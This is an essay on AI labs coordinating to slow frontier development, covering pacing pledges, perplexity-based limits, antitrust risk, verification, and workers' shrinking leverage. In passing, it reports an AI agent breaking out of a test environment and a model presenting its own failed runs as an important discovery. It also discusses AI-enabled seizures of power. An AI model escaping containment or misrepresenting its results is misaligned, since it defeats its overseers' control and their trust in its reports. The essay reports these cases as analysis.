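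Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In September, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California made the same request. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. The legislators did not see this as a replacement for laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

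### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some labs had already made their own caution depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind also warns in its Frontier Safety Framework that its compliance may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

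Anthropic went further in February 2026. Time reported that it had dropped a commitment in its original 2023 policy to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

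In its founding charter of 2018, OpenAI made a bolder promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. In the more recent *Our principles*, the company writes more vaguely that it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

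Under these safety policies, a lab holds back until it decides that a rival has been careless, whereas under a conditional pledge it races until enough others have signed. Everyone can see when enough labs have signed, but each lab judges for itself whether a rival has been careless, and it has a strong commercial interest in the answer. If one lab then relaxes its safeguards, it may give the next lab a reason to do the same, much as the firms that were holding out against AI gave in one after another.

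The labs have sometimes done more than these policies require. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

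At the end of November, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic would take alone. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic is prepared to wait two weeks by itself, but four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so the shorter wait did not seem to alarm investors.

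### What the labs would agree to limit

Labs that promise to slow down together need to agree on what "slow" means. In late November 2026, Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

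A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity on that passage is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better model would have a lower one, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

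On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

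OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared, or cautious labs would fall behind. But Constantin reports that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that labs obeyed it, or any penalty for breaking it. In the first of the two games above, an agreement could work without checks or a penalty, but the labs would still need to know what they were promising.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed Pachocki's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage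 in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. Labs could also game it, and a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

OpenAI's figures support the first of these objections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

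Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a limit would fail to stop. Ivanov compared models that anyone can download, using their scores on an index that combines many capability tests. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. It would probably slow progress by less than that, since labs that could not improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure that the result applies to the frontier labs' private models.

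Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, partly because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of one in 2⁶⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, the first has a perplexity of 2⁶, or 64, and the second has a perplexity of 2³, or 8. Calculating the score per character instead of per token would fix this problem, but the labs would still have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of their training data.

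### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Competing companies may not freely agree to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement between rivals to limit output without considering its benefits. A joint pause would mean fewer new models, and customers would go on paying for older ones. The labs could ask a court to weigh the benefits of a pause, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on price competition kept buildings safe.

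Competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing a contract. In the 1930s, a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them all to restrict cheap showings, and each could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. The distributors went along with the plan, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that this was enough for an illegal conspiracy, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. A public promise to pause if named rivals do the same looks uncomfortably similar, because the condition that protects a firm from pausing alone also makes its promise look like an offer to those rivals.

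Two other kinds of conduct carry much less legal risk. Companies may make similar decisions independently, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone is not enough to support an antitrust lawsuit. They may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The Pacing the Frontier letter made such a request. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed it, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

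On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Altman's and Musk's favourable responses to Amodei's September essay. But agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing to slow down, and the subscribers will need evidence that the companies agreed to do so.

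Even a weak lawsuit can deter companies, because those that lose must pay three times the damage. Suppose a court found that a pause had made ten million subscribers overpay by $2 a month for a year. The damage would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. In the first payoff table, each lab gets 3 if both pause, and a lab that races alone gets 2. If the threat of lawsuits lowers the value of joint pausing by more than 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is no longer enough because a lab does better by racing even when it is sure that the other will pause.

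Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, the Associated Press reported, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A pause that kept rivals from catching up would help the leader, whatever the leader's motives.

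In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law, provided they did it properly. Regulators could similarly tell labs that they may compare safety tests but not launch dates or prices.

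Guidance would protect the labs less than an exemption would, because customers could still sue. It would make talks about safety much less risky, but it probably wouldn't do the same for a joint pause. Such a pause would be safest for the labs if Congress ordered it, and they would then no longer need to trust each other's promises.

### Checking that labs keep their word

Outsiders can check some promises much more easily than others. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors could look for one in chip records and electricity use. But serving customers also takes a lot of power, and a lab could hide some reinforcement learning among that work. It is even harder for outsiders to see whether researchers are using a new model to improve the next one.

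Amodei's proposals for legislation include a partial answer. One of the five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is that outside evaluators should work inside the labs with the same kind of access as employees, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators could read training logs and ask engineers about their work. Rival labs would have to trust them with their secrets, which is one reason to choose evaluators who work for none of the labs.

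Repeated checks help even if each one is unreliable. If a monthly inspection has a one in five chance of catching a secret training run, six of them have a 74% chance of catching it. In the second payoff table, the penalty for cheating would then need to be only about 1.4. But inspectors also have to be quick. If a lab has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, a monthly inspection may not find a breach until after the 14 days are over.

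The labs would also need someone to impose the penalty. Each lab could leave a large deposit with a third party, as in the engineers' pledge, and lose it if it broke the agreement. Deposits might suit a private agreement, but they would be strong evidence that the agreement existed if subscribers sued.

Labs outside the agreement can carry on developing models. If the members pause for 12 months and the nearest outsider is eight months behind, it will be four months ahead when the members resume. It could also hire researchers frustrated by the pause and sell to customers who want newer models. A pause much shorter than the members' lead avoids most of this. The biologists who postponed their experiments before the Asilomar conference waited only a few months and had hardly any competitors outside their agreement.

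For a longer pause, members would want the right to restart if an outsider came close. This clause might persuade more labs to join, but it would have the same weakness as the labs' safety policies unless someone independent decided how close the outsider was.

Outsiders may also slow down when the leaders do. Some developers train their models partly on the output of better ones, a practice called distillation. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If the leaders released nothing new for a year, developers who rely on it would have less to copy. Outsiders with enough chips and good researchers of their own would be much less affected.

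A promise among American companies does not bind labs in other countries, which is a good reason for the letter to have asked for an international effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki had earlier proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Governments could bring in some outsiders by making access to advanced chips depend on membership, which a pledge among rival companies could not do by itself.

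## What happens to workers' power as AI does their work

Engineers who pledge to stop work together have leverage only if their labs cannot carry on without them. That may change, because the labs are trying to build AI that can do the engineers' jobs. The worry rests on a short argument:

1. A refusal has force because the organisation needs the people who refuse.
2. AI reduces the number of people an organisation needs.
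3. So refusals lose force as AI improves.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation. They expect strikes and boycotts, two of the ways people deliberately steer an economy, to weaken. A harmful industry could staff itself with AI, unions would lose bargaining power because employers could use AI instead, and consumers would have comparatively less money to withhold. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might come to resemble one funded by oil, which needs little from its citizens and has less reason to listen to them.

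Tom Davidson and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 about seizures of power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse to help. A small group whose AI systems surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking might not need their help. Davidson and colleagues thought that leaders of frontier AI projects were among the people most likely to attempt such a seizure. If they are right, labs could find it easiest to ignore employees' refusals at the time when those refusals could matter most.

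The first premise is incomplete, because organisations also give way when they are embarrassed. Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit after newspaper reports, although Microsoft's staff had never threatened the company's output. Even an employee who is easy to replace can embarrass a company by leaking a damaging document. But automation may weaken this pressure too, because a company with fewer employees has fewer people who could reveal what it is doing, and it can more easily work out who did.

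### How much of the labs' work AI does

The labs report that AI writes most of their code. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80% for May, and the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives 90% in October. These figures probably measure different things, since the share is unlikely to have fallen and then risen again. TechSpot reports that Google's figure rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. Greg Brockman said in April that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote about as much of its code as Anthropic's did, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

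Nobody can tell from these percentages how many engineers a lab could do without. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that there is no known way to convert the share of AI-written code into a gain in engineers' speed. If ten engineers write 1,000 lines of code a day and AI adds 9,000 lines of simple tools and tests, AI writes 90% of the code, but the company still needs all ten engineers.

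Output per person is a better guide. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In March it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks that is somewhat high too. If the median were right, a lab could keep up its old pace with 250 of every 1,000 engineers, but it would still need all 1,000 to produce four times as much, which labs in a race have good reason to want.

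A striking case is Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the program's 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised about 64 copies of Claude at the busiest times. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

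This is good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the labour in a well-defined job. Claude had a finished program to copy and a test suite with more than a million checks to verify the copy. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. But it did not put three engineers out of work, since the team, according to Sumner, would never have attempted it by hand. It also relied on someone who knew Bun extremely well. Early on, copies of Claude began overwriting one another's work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. If he had refused to take part, Anthropic might have struggled to find an equally capable supervisor.

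AI does worse when the job is less clearly defined. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment in which it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

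When Epoch tested newer models in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. This is partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had earlier dropped a simple chart-making task because a model could usually do it at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, models will always fail the ones that are left. Still, Epoch evidently needs people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the newsletter that announced the October results, also advertised new jobs there.

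Anthropic also reports that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out, but the gap may be closing. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since the researchers had erred in every case, the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

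The second premise is therefore true of many tasks but not yet of whole research teams. Anthropic intends to go further. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is to make AI that builds better AI. Whether it will succeed is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anthropic accepts that a shortage of chips or energy could slow progress, or that giving AI good research judgement might require a new idea, but it thinks a stall is unlikely.

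### A thousand engineers or twenty

Even if AI reduces the number of people a lab needs, its workers may not lose power. Each person who remains may be harder to replace, and a small group may find it easier to act together.

Suppose a lab needs 1,000 engineers today and will need only 20 in a few years, each directing many AI agents. Suppose also that 1% of engineers would refuse dangerous work even if nobody else did.

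| | 1,000 engineers | 20 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers who would halve the workforce | 500 | 10 |
| Pairs of colleagues | 499,500 | 190 |
| Chance that at least one would refuse alone | Almost 100% | 18% |
| Cost of a $15 million bonus for everyone | $15 billion | $300 million |

Small groups can meet easily and, as Olson argued, are less tempted to free-ride than large ones. But a group of 20 will probably contain nobody willing to go first, and management can much more easily afford to buy the loyalty of 20 people than of 1,000.

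Suppose AI lets 20 engineers do the work of 1,000. If replacing each of the 1,000 would have cost $500,000, losing all of them would have cost $500 million. The 20 have as much leverage in total only if losing each one costs $25 million, or 50 times as much. Losing one could cost that much if each of them directs work that 50 people used to do and nobody else understands it.

Losing the 20 engineers it kept could also cost the company far less, because many of the 980 it let go know its systems and may want their jobs back. AI could also help newcomers learn the code faster by explaining it. The remaining engineers would be powerful only if they knew things that neither their former colleagues nor the AI knew.

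Management also decides who stays. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 engineers would object to a dangerous project. If the company kept 20 engineers at random, about six would be objectors, and the chance of keeping none would be less than one in 1,000. But managers who knew who the objectors were could keep 20 of the other 700. Public letters help managers identify objectors, which gives engineers who expect job cuts another reason to sign anonymously.

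Engineers who spend their days working with AI agents may hardly know one another, even in a workforce of twenty, and people are less likely to risk their jobs alongside strangers. One Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and felt that each request to Claude was a lost chance to work with a person.

Some of the remaining staff may have a different kind of power because they check the AI's work. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Reviewers who stopped work could then delay everything awaiting their review, but their company might respond by reviewing less. An automated reviewer already reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures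 of its website. A lab that relied on an automated reviewer during a strike might launch on time with a less safe product.

### What Google's employees think

People at Google disagree about whether they still have power. Those who spoke to Nolan in May, after the company signed its Pentagon agreement, thought they had lost much of it, partly because of layoffs. A DeepMind researcher said that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry and making protest harder. The researcher still hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to win more openness about such contracts.

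DeepMind's union organisers in London were much more confident in interviews for Steinhorn's December article. They believe their colleagues are hard to replace because their skills are scarce. Both groups could be right, because Google can replace an ordinary programmer more easily than a leading AI researcher. That cannot be the whole explanation, since one of the pessimists also worked at DeepMind. The organisers also have a reason to sound confident, because people are more likely to vote for a union they expect to achieve something.

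The organisers told Steinhorn that researchers should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI could replace them too. This advice is sensible even if they are wrong about when that will happen. Workers who are scarce today could win a contractual right to refuse military projects and still have it when they are easier to replace, at least until the contract expires. But only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% of workers in other industries.

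Employees who own shares could also keep some influence, because their votes would count just as much after AI took over their work. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that helps govern the company. In this case, the employees' votes matter only if the founders agree.

### Customers and suppliers

Automation inside a lab does not directly weaken a consumer boycott, because OpenAI loses $20 from a cancelled $20 subscription whether a person or a model wrote the software. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a later stage, when AI has replaced so much human labour that people have less to spend. A household whose income fell by half would have far less spending to withhold, while companies run largely by AI might account for more of the labs' sales.

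Large business customers may gain leverage over AI companies in the meantime. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company can cut its payroll when sales fall, but it may have to keep paying for computing it has committed to, so losing a large customer could hurt it more than if those costs were wages. LeMagIT lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers among the risks to the company's stability.

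Suppliers of chips and data centres also become more important as labs replace labour with computing. In the Bun rewrite, $165,000 of computing did work that would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. A lab that does this has fewer employees who can stop its work, but it depends more on the firms that control choke points in its supply chain. Those firms have so far shown little interest in refusing customers over safety.

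AI labs become suppliers of labour to everyone else. A bank that replaces most of its programmers with Claude no longer has to worry about a programmers' strike, but Anthropic could then stop much of the bank's work by cutting off its access. The bank could protect itself by keeping a second company's model ready, as the Pentagon has learned to do. It would also want a model that followed orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI officials partly because properly controlled AI would not defy orders out of personal conviction. The appeals court's worry about Claude's reliability suggests that governments cannot yet count on such obedience.

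### How to tell whether workers are losing power

The most direct measure of workers' power would be how long a project takes to recover when someone leaves. If a lab needed four months to recover from losing a senior engineer in 2024 and needs three weeks in 2027, its engineers have lost most of their power to delay it. Researchers would have to compare people in similar jobs, because the average recovery time could also fall if the hardest people to replace had already left.

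A lab could also use holidays to test how much it depends on its staff, by comparing how many experiments it completes in an ordinary week with how many it completes when nearly everyone is away. If the number falls by 90%, the lab still needs its people, and if it falls by 10%, a short strike would barely slow it. A week may be too short to tell, because staff can leave AI agents a long list of tasks before they go. Two or three weeks would be more informative, especially if the agents ran into problems they could not solve.

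Changes in pay would help show whether the remaining staff had become scarcer. If a lab halves its research staff but has to triple pay to keep the rest, each remaining researcher has probably gained power. If pay falls along with headcount, they have probably lost power both individually and as a group.

Tests like Epoch's could track how many kinds of work AI can finish to a professional standard without help. The count should still include tasks AI has already mastered, or the results won't show how far it has progressed. Anthropic already records how often its staff correct Claude or take over from it mid-task, and says the rate has fallen steadily for a year.

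The labs hold most of this information and may have reasons to slant it. During a dispute, managers would want staff to think AI could do their jobs, while organisers would want staff to think it couldn't. Outside evaluators with access to a lab's records could give both sides a more reliable answer, preferably before anyone threatens to strike.
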